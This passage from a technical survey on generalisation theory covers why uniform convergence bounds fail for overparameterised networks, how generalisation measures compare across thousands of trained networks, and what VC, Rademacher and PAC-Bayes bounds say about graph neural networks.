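So w₂ is just the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

With m = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, the signal part of the output on a new input is 2mu · 2yu = 4y. The noise part is a sum of 1,000 inner products of independent random vectors, with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(m/N), or about 1. The classifier errs only if the noise has the opposite sign to the signal and is larger in size, which happens about four times in 100,000. On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise vector, whose squared length adds another 32 in the correct direction.

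If we reverse the sign of the noise coordinates in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the noise term becomes −32 and the classifier gets all the modified examples wrong.

| Input | Signal part × label | Noise part × label | Output × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 (correct) |
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 (correct) |
| Training example with flipped noise | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 (wrong) |

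Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so the flipped dataset S′ is exactly as likely to occur as the original dataset S.

A uniform convergence bound with failure probability δ allows excluding a set of datasets with total probability at most δ. The smallest class the bound can use consists of the classifiers learned from the remaining datasets. The excluded set can't vary from one classifier to another, so the bound must hold for every classifier in this class on every remaining dataset.

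Let δ = 0.05, so at most 5% of datasets fall outside the collection. Flipping the noise does not change a dataset's probability, so at most another 5% have a flipped partner outside it. Both S and S′ are therefore in the collection for at least 90% of draws. The classifier learned from such an S typically has a test error of 0.00004 but an error of 1 on S′, so no valid uniform bound can be below 0.9999. Nagarajan and Kolter prove more generally that if N is large enough relative to m, the test error is at most ε while the tightest two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε.

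A norm bound fails here for the same reason as on MNIST. The weight vector has length 6√m, the inputs have length 5.7 and the training margin is 36. The usual ratio divides the product of the weight and input lengths by the product of the margin and √m, so it is 0.94 before any constants, however large m is.

Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in these settings. Setting w₂ to zero would leave a classifier with few enough weights for ordinary bounds to apply, but those bounds would not explain why the original classifier generalises.

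They found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the training set grew from about 4,000 points to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which gives a dataset with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset, because its decision boundary bends so far around each training point that the nearest point on the other sphere falls on the wrong side.

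Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that stochastic gradient descent generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions near the training data. Their evidence is limited to artificial tasks, where symmetry makes it possible to construct a dataset that the network misclassifies despite its low test error. Photographs have no such obvious symmetry. The result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

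### One-sided bounds and surrogates

A guarantee about new data only needs R − R̂ to be small. A two-sided bound limits |R − R̂|, so it also rules out a training risk far above the test risk, which would do no harm. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) points out that the failures above are all of this harmless kind.

They also show that the argument can't be extended to one-sided bounds. If an algorithm nearly always produces a classifier with test error below ε, we can use the class of all classifiers with test error below ε. Every member then has R − R̂ below ε on every dataset, since R̂ can't be negative. This bound is valid but circular, because using it requires first showing that the test error is small. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged that their result covers only two-sided bounds, and replied that existing techniques are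 all two-sided and hard to make one-sided. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) repeats the objection, but notes that for Rademacher complexity the two directions differ only by a small constant.

Zhou and colleagues offer a uniform convergence bound that is not circular and covers only functions with zero training error. In a noisy linear regression problem where two-sided bounds fail, they prove that a weight vector has low test error if it is short and fits the data exactly, though neither property is enough alone.

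Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different classifier. They compare the learned classifier ĥ with a surrogate Q, which exists only for the analysis, and split the expected gap into three parts:

E[R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] = E[R(ĥ) − R(Q)] + E[R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + E[R̂(Q) − R̂(ĥ)]

Uniform convergence now has to bound only the middle term, so it needs to hold only for the class of possible surrogates. One must also prove separately that Q and ĥ have similar test risk and similar training risk.

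They demonstrate this on a variant of the flipped-noise example. The inputs are strings of bits, labelled by whether at most half the bits are ones. The learned classifier is right on every string except the exact opposites of its training strings. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, the training error is zero and the test error is below 10⁻²⁶. But a dataset made of the opposites is as likely as the original, and the classifier gets every string in it wrong, so any two-sided bound on the classifier is close to 1.

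The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training string with random bits and averages over the possibilities. It is then wrong on a given opposite with a probability of only about 2⁻ᵏ, and its expected test risk equals the original's. For these 1,000 strings, Negrea and colleagues' bound on the expected gap is about 15 when k is 10, which is vacuous, and 0.014 when k is 20.

Negrea and colleagues agree that uniform convergence fails for the learned classifier itself, and they prove this both here and for linear regression with a minimum-norm solution. They instead apply it to a surrogate classifier as one step in a longer proof, so how much it explains depends on the other steps. In the flipped-noise example, the natural surrogate is the classifier with w₂ set to zero, and its bound is easy to prove. The hard part is showing that w₂ barely matters on new inputs, which came from calculating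 the standard deviation 32√(m/N) and not from uniform convergence. For a real network, someone would have to find a surrogate and show that its risks are close to the network's. If the surrogate does not depend on the data at all, uniform convergence holds trivially and the decomposition gives no information.

The hypothesis class can also depend on the training set. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) reviews bounds that cover only the weights training passes through on the given data. Some of these bounds are not vacuous, but they need an extra term or a stability assumption to account for the class's dependence on the data. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument relies on testing a classifier learned from one dataset on another, and a class that changes with the dataset avoids that pairing.

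### Comparing measures on thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether vacuous bounds still rise and fall with the real generalisation gap. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to the same low loss, one for each combination of three values of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repeat runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They computed 40 measures, many of them taken from bounds.

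Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the average over pairs of networks of +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap and −1 otherwise. A measure can score well just by tracking one influential setting. For example, a measure that captured depth perfectly but was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also computed τ among networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which reduces that measure's score to 0.11.

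| Measure | τ, all pairs | Average over single settings | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Spectral norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

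The spectral bound ranks about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order, partly because dropout tends to reduce the generalization gap but increases the norms. Sharpness, which measures how small a change to the weights is enough to raise the training error to 10%, did best.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object that averages hide failures. They tested 24 of these measures on pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as depth 3 against depth 4. They trained ten networks at each setting and ignored differences too small to distinguish from noise. Across about 1.6 million rankings, every measure ranked at least one pair of settings wrongly every time.

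Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but some norm-based measures increased with the training set size m in small networks, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found. Most measures predicted the effect of depth poorly, although a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. The effect of width was hard to test because width barely changed the generalisation gap, and the differences exceeded the noise in only 328 of 4,000 comparisons.

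Requiring a measure never to fail is a severe test, and some measures passed it on 90% of the comparisons for SVHN alone. But the two studies also disagree about average performance. Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance. Most of the networks in Jiang and colleagues' study used dropout and those in Dziugaite and colleagues' study did not, so a measure's success may depend on which networks it is tested on.

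More recent work casts doubt on these successes. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a 50-layer ResNet on images of clothing and computed the path norm, the best of the norm measures in the table. With one common optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no steady trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised the path norm above 100,000, although the test error barely changed.

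A leading PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to training settings, but gave almost the same values for MNIST, clothing and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis found a bound that ranked the three datasets correctly, but it uses the probability that random weights fit the training data, so it can't reflect the effect of the optimiser.

### Limits on any tight bound

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, when a model is overparameterised, no measure can be close to the true test risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Their result covers uniform convergence bounds and any other formula that uses only the hypothesis class, the training set and the learned function.

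The proof compares two learning algorithms on the worst case described earlier, D shattered points with random labels. The first algorithm outputs one fixed function whenever that function fits the training data. If the function happens to be the true labelling, the test error is 0. The second algorithm picks at random from the functions that fit the data, so its test error is again at least about (D − m)/2D. The training set and the learned function are the same in both cases. A formula that uses only these gives the same value in both, so it is wrong by at least (D − m)/4D in one of them. With D = 1.2 million and m = 50,000, that is 0.24.

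A formula that also accounts for the learning algorithm could tell these two apart. Gastpar and colleagues show that such formulas have a different limit, and illustrate it with parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among a chosen set of bits is odd. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than bits, several parity functions may fit the data, and an algorithm that learns some of them well must favour those. The test error is 0 if it picks the true function and 1/2 otherwise, but the training data can be identical in both cases. Any estimate of the test error is therefore off by at least 0.25 with a probability of at least 14%. In a similar problem with 11 labels, estimates are off by at least 0.45 more than 40% of the time.

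*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) reaches a related conclusion, that bounds of the usual type must sometimes be very loose for minimum-norm linear regression.

These theorems do not rule out a bound that is tight for photographs. Parity functions are very different from image labels, although some networks can learn them with stochastic gradient descent. Gastpar and colleagues accept that others may not care about tightness on every distribution. They advise anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models to state which data or algorithms it is meant to be tight for.

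Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* that leave-one-out testing, which retrains without one example and tests on it, gives accurate estimates for any algorithm whose output changes little when one example is removed. They also treat a memorising classifier, which consists of a simple base classifier and a list of its training mistakes with the correct labels. The memorising classifier's training error is always zero, so it gives no information.

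A classifier made of a simple base classifier and a list of memorised exceptions fails on a new input exactly when the base classifier is wrong and the input is not on the list. Feldman and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the share of training examples that the base classifier gets wrong and that occur only once in the sample. If the base classifier is wrong on 300 of 10,000 training emails, and 60 of those 300 occur more than once, the estimated test error is 2.4%. The estimate is accurate if the base classifier comes from a class whose VC dimension is well below the number of examples. A deep network is not already divided into a simple classifier and a list of exceptions, so applying the method to one would first require finding such a division.

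## The VC dimension of graph neural networks

The VC dimension D of a GNN that classifies whole graphs is harder to find than that of an ordinary network, because the GNN's computation grows with the input graph while its number of weights stays fixed.

### Unrolling the network over a graph

Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner (2018), in *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of graph and recursive neural networks*, proved the first upper bounds, for the original GNN design of 2009, which repeats one message-passing step until the node representations settle. D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2024), in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*, used the same kind of proof for modern layered networks and reached a bound of the same order.

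The proof starts by writing out every number the network computes on one graph. A network with L layers of width h computes LNh numbers on a graph of N nodes, one for each unit in each layer at each node, plus an output. For example, a two-layer network of width 128 computes about 126,000 numbers on a graph of 492 nodes. Each number is a simple function of the weights and earlier numbers, so the output can be written as one long formula.

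As in the proof for ordinary ReLU networks, the next step is to fix the inputs, here D graphs, and count the labellings that the p weights can produce. For each graph, the weight settings that put the output on the border between the two classes form a surface. These surfaces cut the space of weights into pieces, and shattering the graphs requires at least 2^D pieces.

The sigmoid and tanh activations do not produce polynomials, as ReLU does, but their derivatives are polynomials in the functions themselves. For example, the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh². Mathematicians call functions built in this way Pfaffian. A theorem of Khovanskii limits the number of solutions that equations between them can have, much as the degree of a polynomial limits its number of roots. Karpinski and Macintyre turned the theorem into a VC bound for ordinary networks in 1997. If the formula for one graph contains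 H numbers, the bound on D is of order p²H². A network has at least one weight for every unit, so H is at most of order pN, and therefore

D ≤ O(p⁴N²)

D'Inverno and colleagues collected the known upper bounds for several types of network. In the table, N is the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a sequence, and C is the number of node colours, explained below.

| Network | Piecewise polynomial activation (such as ReLU) | tanh or sigmoid |
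|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multilayer | p² | p⁴ |
| Recurrent, for sequences | p²N | p⁴N² |
| Original GNN | p²N log N | p⁴N² |
| Modern message-passing GNN | p log(Cp) + p log N | p⁴N² or p⁴C² |

Scarselli and colleagues found VC dimension bounds for graph neural networks comparable to those for recurrent networks, although they had expected that graphs, being more general than sequences, might raise the VC dimension.

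Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*, converted the result into a bound on the generalisation gap. A layer of width h has about h² weights, so p⁴N² becomes h⁸N², and the bound, which is of order √(D/m), becomes h⁴N/√m. One of their datasets, COLLAB, contains 5,000 scientific collaboration networks with up to 492 nodes each, and they trained on 4,500 of them. With h = 128, N = 492 and m = 4,500, the bound is about 2 billion, before constants. Jegelka uses a form of the bound that counts the hidden units separately from the weights, which gives h³N/√m, or about 15 million.

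Mohri's sharper bound stops rising near 1.18, so the figure of 2 billion is easier to interpret as a number of training graphs. If the constant is 1, D is 1.7 × 10²², and the sharper bound falls below 1 only with about 10²³ graphs.

D'Inverno and colleagues suspect that the large powers for tanh and sigmoid come from the limits of current mathematics, and they have no lower bounds showing that the powers are necessary. But even if a better proof showed that D was only equal to the number of weights, the bound for 4,500 graphs would still be vacuous for the network that Liao and colleagues trained on COLLAB, which has about 64,000 weights.

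D'Inverno and colleagues also tested whether the gap between training and test accuracy follows the trends their bounds predict. They trained GNNs on two sets of molecules and one of proteins, with widths from 8 to 128 and two to six layers, and report that the gap was consistent with the bounds. This is weak support, because any measure that rises with width would also agree with the experiment. Their bound on D grows with the sixth power of the width, so the bound on the gap rises about 4,000-fold between widths 8 and 128, while the accuracy gap itself can't exceed 100%.

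### Colouring nodes

Another way to find D starts from the graphs that a message-passing GNN can't tell apart. The 1-WL (Weisfeiler-Leman) test compares two graphs by colouring their nodes. All nodes start with the same colour, or with colours that represent their features. In each round, two nodes that share a colour get different colours if their neighbours' colours differ, counting repeats. The test stops when a round splits no colour. If the two graphs then have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs.

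Take the molecules 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane, and ignore the hydrogen atoms. Each has a chain of five carbon atoms and a sixth carbon attached to the chain, at the second atom in one molecule and at the middle atom in the other. After the first round, an atom's colour stands for its number of neighbours. Both molecules have one atom with three neighbours, two with two and three with one, so the colours match. The second round takes account of the neighbours' colours:

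| Type of atom after two rounds | 2-methylpentane | 3-methylpentane |
|---|---|---|
| End atom next to the branching atom | 2 | 1 |
| End atom next to an atom with two neighbours | 1 | 2 |
| Two neighbours: the branching atom and an end atom | 0 | 2 |
| Two neighbours: the branching atom and an atom with two neighbours | 1 | 0 |
| Two neighbours: an end atom and an atom with two neighbours | 1 | 0 |
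| Branching atom next to two end atoms | 1 | 0 |
| Branching atom next to one end atom | 0 | 1 |

The counts differ, so 1-WL distinguishes the molecules in two rounds. It cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all twelve nodes share one colour in every round.

The same limit applies to message-passing GNNs, because a layer uses the same information about a node and its neighbours as one round of 1-WL. Two nodes with the same colour after L rounds therefore have the same representation after L layers, whatever the weights. Every message-passing GNN gives the ring and the two triangles the same output. Conversely, earlier work had shown that for any two graphs that 1-WL distinguishes, some GNN can separate them.

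### Counting distinguishable graphs

*WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) uses this equivalence to find the VC dimension D. If GNNs shatter a set of graphs, then for any two graphs in the set some GNN gives them different labels, so 1-WL must distinguish every pair. D therefore can't exceed the largest number of graphs that 1-WL can tell apart from one another. For graphs up to a fixed size with binary features, the paper proves that sufficiently wide GNNs shatter a set of that many graphs, so D equals this maximum.

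Without node features there are 18 different graphs of up to four nodes. 1-WL distinguishes all of them, so D is 18 for wide GNNs with enough layers. D grows quickly with graph size. 1-WL distinguishes any two different trees (connected graphs without cycles), and there are about 15 billion trees with 30 nodes. Thirty nodes is the average size of a molecule in NCI1, a dataset of 4,110 compounds screened against cancer cells. Many of the 30-node trees could not be molecules, but about 4.1 billion of them have at most four neighbours per node, as the carbon skeletons of alkanes do.

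This result is stronger evidence than the p⁴N² bound because it gives the exact value of D, which a sharper proof could not reduce. But it applies to networks of unlimited width, and a network of fixed width has a smaller D.

For a fixed width, Morris and colleagues bound D by the number of colours in a graph instead of the number of nodes. Nodes with the same colour have the same representation, so the unrolled formula computes each colour only once. A star with 999 outer nodes around a centre has only two colours. For a ReLU network with L layers and at most C colours per graph, D is at most of order L·p·log(Cp), and no proof could improve the dependence on C by more than a constant factor. A three-layer network of width 128 has about 99,000 weights in their count. With 30 colours per graph, L·p·log(Cp) is about 4.6 million before constants, and a bound below 1 would need some 25 million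 molecules.

If graph size and the number of colours are unlimited, the VC dimension depends on the precision of the weights. Morris and colleagues bound it from above and below by the number of bits in the largest weight. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (Daniëls and Geerts, 2024) shows that with unlimited precision, even a GNN with one parameter has infinite VC dimension, like the one-parameter sine-wave classifier.

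Morris and colleagues conclude that more complex graph structure, as measured by 1-WL, worsens generalisation. D'Inverno and colleagues point out that although more colours within each graph raise the VC dimension, more colours across the training set make that set more informative, because graphs with identical colours are copies of the same example. The number of distinguishable graphs in the whole class is a poor guide to which effect is larger on a given dataset.

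### Counting only clear separations

The count of distinguishable graphs includes pairs that a network can barely separate. Franks and colleagues (2023), whose result Vasileiou and colleagues describe in their survey, count only labellings with a margin. Suppose a GNN maps every graph to a vector in a ball of radius r. A labelling counts only if some GNN can place the two classes so that their convex hulls are at least 2λ apart. For sufficiently wide networks, the VC dimension is then of order r²/λ² and does not grow with further width. The lower bound requires graphs with at least r²/λ² nodes.

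This can be small enough to give a non-vacuous bound. If λ is a tenth of r, D is about 100, and with 4,500 graphs Mohri's sharper bound on the gap is 0.48. If λ is a thirtieth of r, D is about 900 and the bound is 1.04, which is vacuous. These figures are rough, because the result has unknown constants and the VC theorem needs corrections for such restricted classes. The margin also depends on the data and the trained network, and the bound doesn't explain why training would produce a large margin.

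A GNN's power to distinguish graphs is not enough to predict how well it generalises. Some GNNs count small patterns such as triangles as well as passing messages, so they distinguish more graphs than 1-WL. A bound based on the number of distinguishable graphs would therefore give them a higher D and a worse guarantee. But Franks and colleagues give conditions under which the extra information increases the margin and so improves the guarantee.

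### Grouping similar graphs

Covering-number bounds take similarity into account in another way. Maskey, Levie, Rauchwerger and Vasileiou have each led work of this kind. They start with a distance between graphs, chosen so that a small change in the graph can change the network's output only slightly. They then cover the whole set of graphs with K balls of some small radius, and treat the graphs in one ball as near-copies of one another. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes gradually with the network's output, a standard argument gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

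R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ (largest variation of the loss within a ball) + sqrt( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m )

The second term accounts for the error in estimating how often a new graph falls into each ball. Smaller balls reduce the first term but increase K. If the radius is zero, the first term is zero and each ball contains only graphs that 1-WL can't tell apart. K is then the number of graphs that 1-WL can distinguish, as in Morris and colleagues' result.

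With 4,500 training graphs and δ = 0.05, the second term is below 1 only if K is below about 3,200. Small graphs without features meet this condition even at radius zero. The bound is 0.13 for the 52 graphs with up to five nodes and at most 0.62 for the 1,252 graphs with up to seven. Allowing eight nodes adds 12,346 graphs, and 1-WL distinguishes all but a small share of them, so the bound is vacuous again.

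For larger graphs, a covering bound depends on how many graphs fit in one ball. To cover the 15 billion trees of 30 nodes with 3,200 balls, each ball would have to contain nearly five million trees on average, and the network's loss would have to be almost constant across them. Levie's 2023 covering holds for graphs of every size, but the number of balls grows doubly exponentially as the radius shrinks, so the resulting bound is vacuous for datasets of ordinary size. A covering bound can be informative when the data fall into a few thousand groups of similar graphs.

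Maskey and colleagues (2022) assume that the graphs in each class come from one random graph model. Large graphs from the same model look alike, so their bound improves as the average number of nodes grows. The VC bound worsens with graph size because it contains the factor N². But Scarselli and colleagues also suggested that generalisation improves with the number of connected nodes, so the growth of their upper bound with N is not evidence that larger graphs are harder to learn from.

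### One graph: the rank of the diffusion matrix

When the task is to label the nodes of one graph, the network shatters sets of nodes instead of sets of graphs. *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar, 2021) uses linear algebra to bound the VC dimension D in this setting.

The last layer of a GCN computes one score for each node, z = SHw, where H is the output of the last hidden layer and w holds the final weights. The sign of the score gives the predicted class. Suppose H is fixed and only w varies. Let r be the rank of SH, the largest number of linearly independent rows. If we take r nodes whose rows are independent, we can choose w to give them any scores, and therefore any labels, so the network shatters these r nodes.

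No set of r + 1 nodes works. Their rows are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of their scores is zero for every w. If we ask for a positive score wherever the coefficient in this sum is positive, and a negative score wherever it is negative, the sum would have to be positive, so no w gives that labelling. D is therefore exactly r. The rank of a product is at most the rank of either factor, and H has one column for each unit, which gives Esser and colleagues' Proposition 1:

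D ≤ min( rank S, width of the last hidden layer )

The rank of S measures how much the graph forces nodes to share predictions. If the graph consists of ten separate groups, with every node linked to all others in its group, the nodes in each group have identical rows in S. The rank is therefore 10, and the network can assign only ten labels independently. Without any links, S is the identity matrix and its rank is n.

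To get a bound on the gap between the error on all n nodes and the error on the m labelled ones, Esser and colleagues put the smaller of the two numbers into a standard VC theorem:

gap ≤ sqrt( (8/m) · ( min(rank S, width) · ln(em) + ln(4/δ) ) )

Cora, a common test case, contains 2,708 machine learning papers linked by citations, each belonging to one of seven topics. The usual experiment trains a network with a hidden layer of 16 units on the topics of 140 papers. VC bounds need two classes, so suppose the task is to decide whether a paper belongs to one chosen topic. With D = 16 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.4. Esser and colleagues simplified the logarithm. Keeping D inside it gives a smaller value, and Mohri's sharper inequality gives one smaller still.

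| Version of the bound | 140 labels | 2,708 labels | Labels needed for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | 2.38 | 0.66 | about 5,000 |
| With D inside the logarithm | 1.77 | 0.55 | about 3,400 |
| Mohri's sharper inequality | 0.95 | 0.29 | about 750 |

The bound in Proposition 1 falls to 0.5 only with nearly twice as many labels as Cora has papers. If every paper has a label, the training error equals the error on all papers, so the true gap is zero, but the bound is still 0.66. With 140 labels the bound is 0.95, which is technically not vacuous but has no practical use. The largest topic covers about 30% of the papers, so a classifier that always answers "no" is already wrong at most about 30% of the time.

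All these figures rely on the limit of 16, which holds only if the hidden layer does not depend on the labels. The proof treats H as a fixed matrix, but training changes H. A GCN with no nonlinearities and a single hidden unit shows the problem. Its scores are S(SXw₁)w₂, where w₁ has one weight for each feature and w₂ is a single number. As w₁ varies, the scores can be S²Xv for any vector v, so D is the rank of S²X. This rank could be as high as 1,433, the number of features in Cora, whereas Proposition 1 gives 1.

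The other limit, rank S, still holds after training, because the scores are always S multiplied by some vector. A bias term can add at most 1 to D. But Esser and colleagues note that the rank is of order n even for random graphs with communities. If the rank were close to 2,708 on Cora, Mohri's sharper bound would fall below 1 only with about 15,000 labels.

### What the rank and width leave out

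The bound does not depend on whether the citations help predict the topic. The width has nothing to do with the graph, so when it is smaller than the rank, as it is on Cora, the bound would be the same for an ordinary network that ignores the links, as Esser and colleagues point out. The rank depends on the links but not on the labels. If someone rewired all the citations at random, averaging over neighbours would mix the topics, but the rank could stay near n, and the bound would hardly change.

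Normalising S does not affect the bound either, because the common normalisation multiplies each row and column of A + I, the adjacency matrix with a link from every node to itself, by a positive number, which never changes the rank. In practice normalisation matters a good deal, because without it the values at nodes with many links grow with every layer. Esser and colleagues mention that an analysis based on the stability of training reflects this benefit, and they then use a Rademacher complexity for the nodes of one graph that also reflects it.

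The bound also does not depend on a GCN's depth, because it involves only S and the last hidden layer. In Esser and colleagues' experiments on random graphs and on Cora, however, the generalisation gap grew markedly over the first three layers and more slowly after that.

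## Rademacher and PAC-Bayes bounds for classifying whole graphs

The VC bounds for graph classification depend on the size of the network and the graphs, but not on the values of the weights. Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, proved the first data-dependent bounds for message-passing GNNs, using Rademacher complexity and the norms of the weight matrices. Liao and colleagues then proved a PAC-Bayes bound and computed both kinds of bound on real datasets. The smallest value was about 4,700, so all the computed bounds were vacuous.

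### A tree for every node

Garg and colleagues study a GNN that uses the same weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, in every message-passing layer. The new representation of node v is

h_v ← φ( W₁ x_v + W₂ ρ( Σ g(h_u) ) )

where x_v holds the features of v, the sum runs over its neighbours u, and φ, ρ and g are fixed functions such as tanh.

A node's final representation depends on a tree with that node at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on, with one level for each round of message passing. Nodes can appear more than once. In a triangle a–b–c, the tree for a has b and c on the first level below the root, and a, c, a and b on the second. Garg and colleagues show that it is enough to bound the Rademacher complexity for single trees. Theorists had already solved a similar problem for recurrent networks. Jegelka notes that a sequence is a tree with a branching factor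 of 1, and that the bounds for the two kinds of network agree in that case.

The rest of the proof swaps the true weights for the nearest entry on a finite list, as the spectral bound for ordinary networks does. Suppose the swap changes each representation at the bottom of the tree by a small amount. A parent adds up the messages from as many as d neighbours, so its own change can be d times larger. It also gets multiplied by C, which is the spectral norm of W₂ times the steepest slopes of φ, ρ and g. The same thing happens on every level, so after t rounds the change can be as large as

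1 + dC + (dC)² + … + (dC)^(t−1)

times the original one.

In COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaboration networks, the most connected researcher has 491 collaborators. Liao and colleagues define d as the maximum degree plus one, so d = 492. For a network with L = 4 layers (three message-passing layers and a readout) and C = 1, the sum is 1 + 492 + 492² = 242,557. The bound multiplies this by d again because it also limits the summed messages, so it grows in proportion to d^(L−1) = 492³, or about 119 million. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of training graphs, so offsetting this factor would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ times as many graphs.

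Adding up the neighbours' changes loosens the bound more than any other step. The proof treats every node on every level as if it had the maximum number of neighbours, and as if all their changes pointed in the same direction. A star with 491 outer nodes has the same maximum degree as the COLLAB graph. Each outer node's only neighbour is the hub, so the hub's tree has only 241,081 nodes on its third level, but the proof uses a count of over 118 million.

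The full factor is not always necessary. Garg and colleagues assume that φ has a maximum output, as tanh does, and their formula uses the smaller of two limits on the size of the messages. The first is the geometric series above. The second comes from the maximum output of φ, because a representation made of 128 numbers between −1 and 1 can't be longer than √128, or about 11.3, however deep the network is. When this second limit is smaller, the bound grows in proportion to d, and the depth appears only inside a logarithm.

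This explains why later papers summarise the same theorem differently. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (Sun and Lin, 2024) lists the bound as growing with the square root of the depth, while Liao and colleagues list d^(L−1) because they allow ReLU, which has no maximum. With 4,500 training graphs and every norm, slope and margin set to 1, the bound on a four-layer network's generalisation gap is about 5 million for tanh and 10¹¹ for ReLU.

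### Adding noise to the weights

McAllester's inequality covers a randomised classifier, but Liao and colleagues wanted a bound for the trained network itself. They used a lemma that Neyshabur and colleagues had proved for ordinary networks. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Suppose that, with a probability above one half, the noise changes every output by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the network without noise satisfies

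R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + sqrt( (2 KL + ln(8m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

As before, R̂_γ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most γ. Noise of this size changes the difference between two outputs by less than γ/2, so a prediction with a margin above γ stays the same. The noise is used only in the proof. Vasileiou and colleagues stress that PAC-Bayes theory is a tool here for proving a result about fixed weights.

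If the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same σ, the divergence KL is |w|²/2σ², where |w| is the length of the vector of all weights. The more noise the network tolerates, the smaller this cost. The remaining work is to find out how much noise is safe. For a GCN with layers W₁, …, W_L and noise matrices U₁, …, U_L, Liao and colleagues prove that the output changes by at most

e · B · d^((L−1)/2) · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ · Σₖ ‖Uₖ‖ / ‖Wₖ‖

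where e ≈ 2.718 and B is the greatest length of a node's feature vector. The inequality requires each ‖Uₖ‖ to be at most ‖Wₖ‖/L. A larger right-hand side means that σ has to be smaller, and the bound on the gap grows by the same factor. On a graph with a single node d is 1, and the result is the existing bound for ordinary ReLU networks. The GCN bound is therefore a norm bound that was already vacuous, multiplied by d^((L−1)/2), which is about 10,900 for four layers on COLLAB.

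The factor of √d per layer arises because Liao and colleagues tracked the length of the longest node representation. They could not simply track the spectral norm of the whole matrix of representations, because applying ReLU to a matrix can increase that norm. One round of normalised averaging can increase the maximum length by a factor of up to √d, and the proof multiplies these worst cases across layers. *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes this inequality as the key lemma behind the GCN bound.

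Even a perfect analysis of the noise might not make the bound non-vacuous. With 4,500 graphs and δ = 0.05, the bound is below 1 only if the divergence is below about 4,490. The network that Liao and colleagues trained on COLLAB has about 64,000 weights, so σ would have to be about 2.7 times the size of a typical weight. The proof uses the same amount of noise for every weight, including those that matter most. The non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for other networks, described later, allow the amount to vary between weights.

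### Width, degree and weight norms

The table below compares the main factors in the three bounds for a message-passing GNN with ReLU, where W₂ is the matrix applied to the neighbours' messages. It leaves out constants and weaker logarithmic factors, and assumes that dC is well above 1, as it was in all of Liao and colleagues' trained networks.

| Bound | Width h | Graph | Norm of W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
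| VC | h⁴ | number of nodes | none |
| Rademacher | h √(ln h) | d^(L−1) | ‖W₂‖^(L−1) |
| PAC-Bayes | √(h ln h) | d^((L+1)(L−2)/L) | ‖W₂‖^((L+1)(L−2)/L) × length of all weights |

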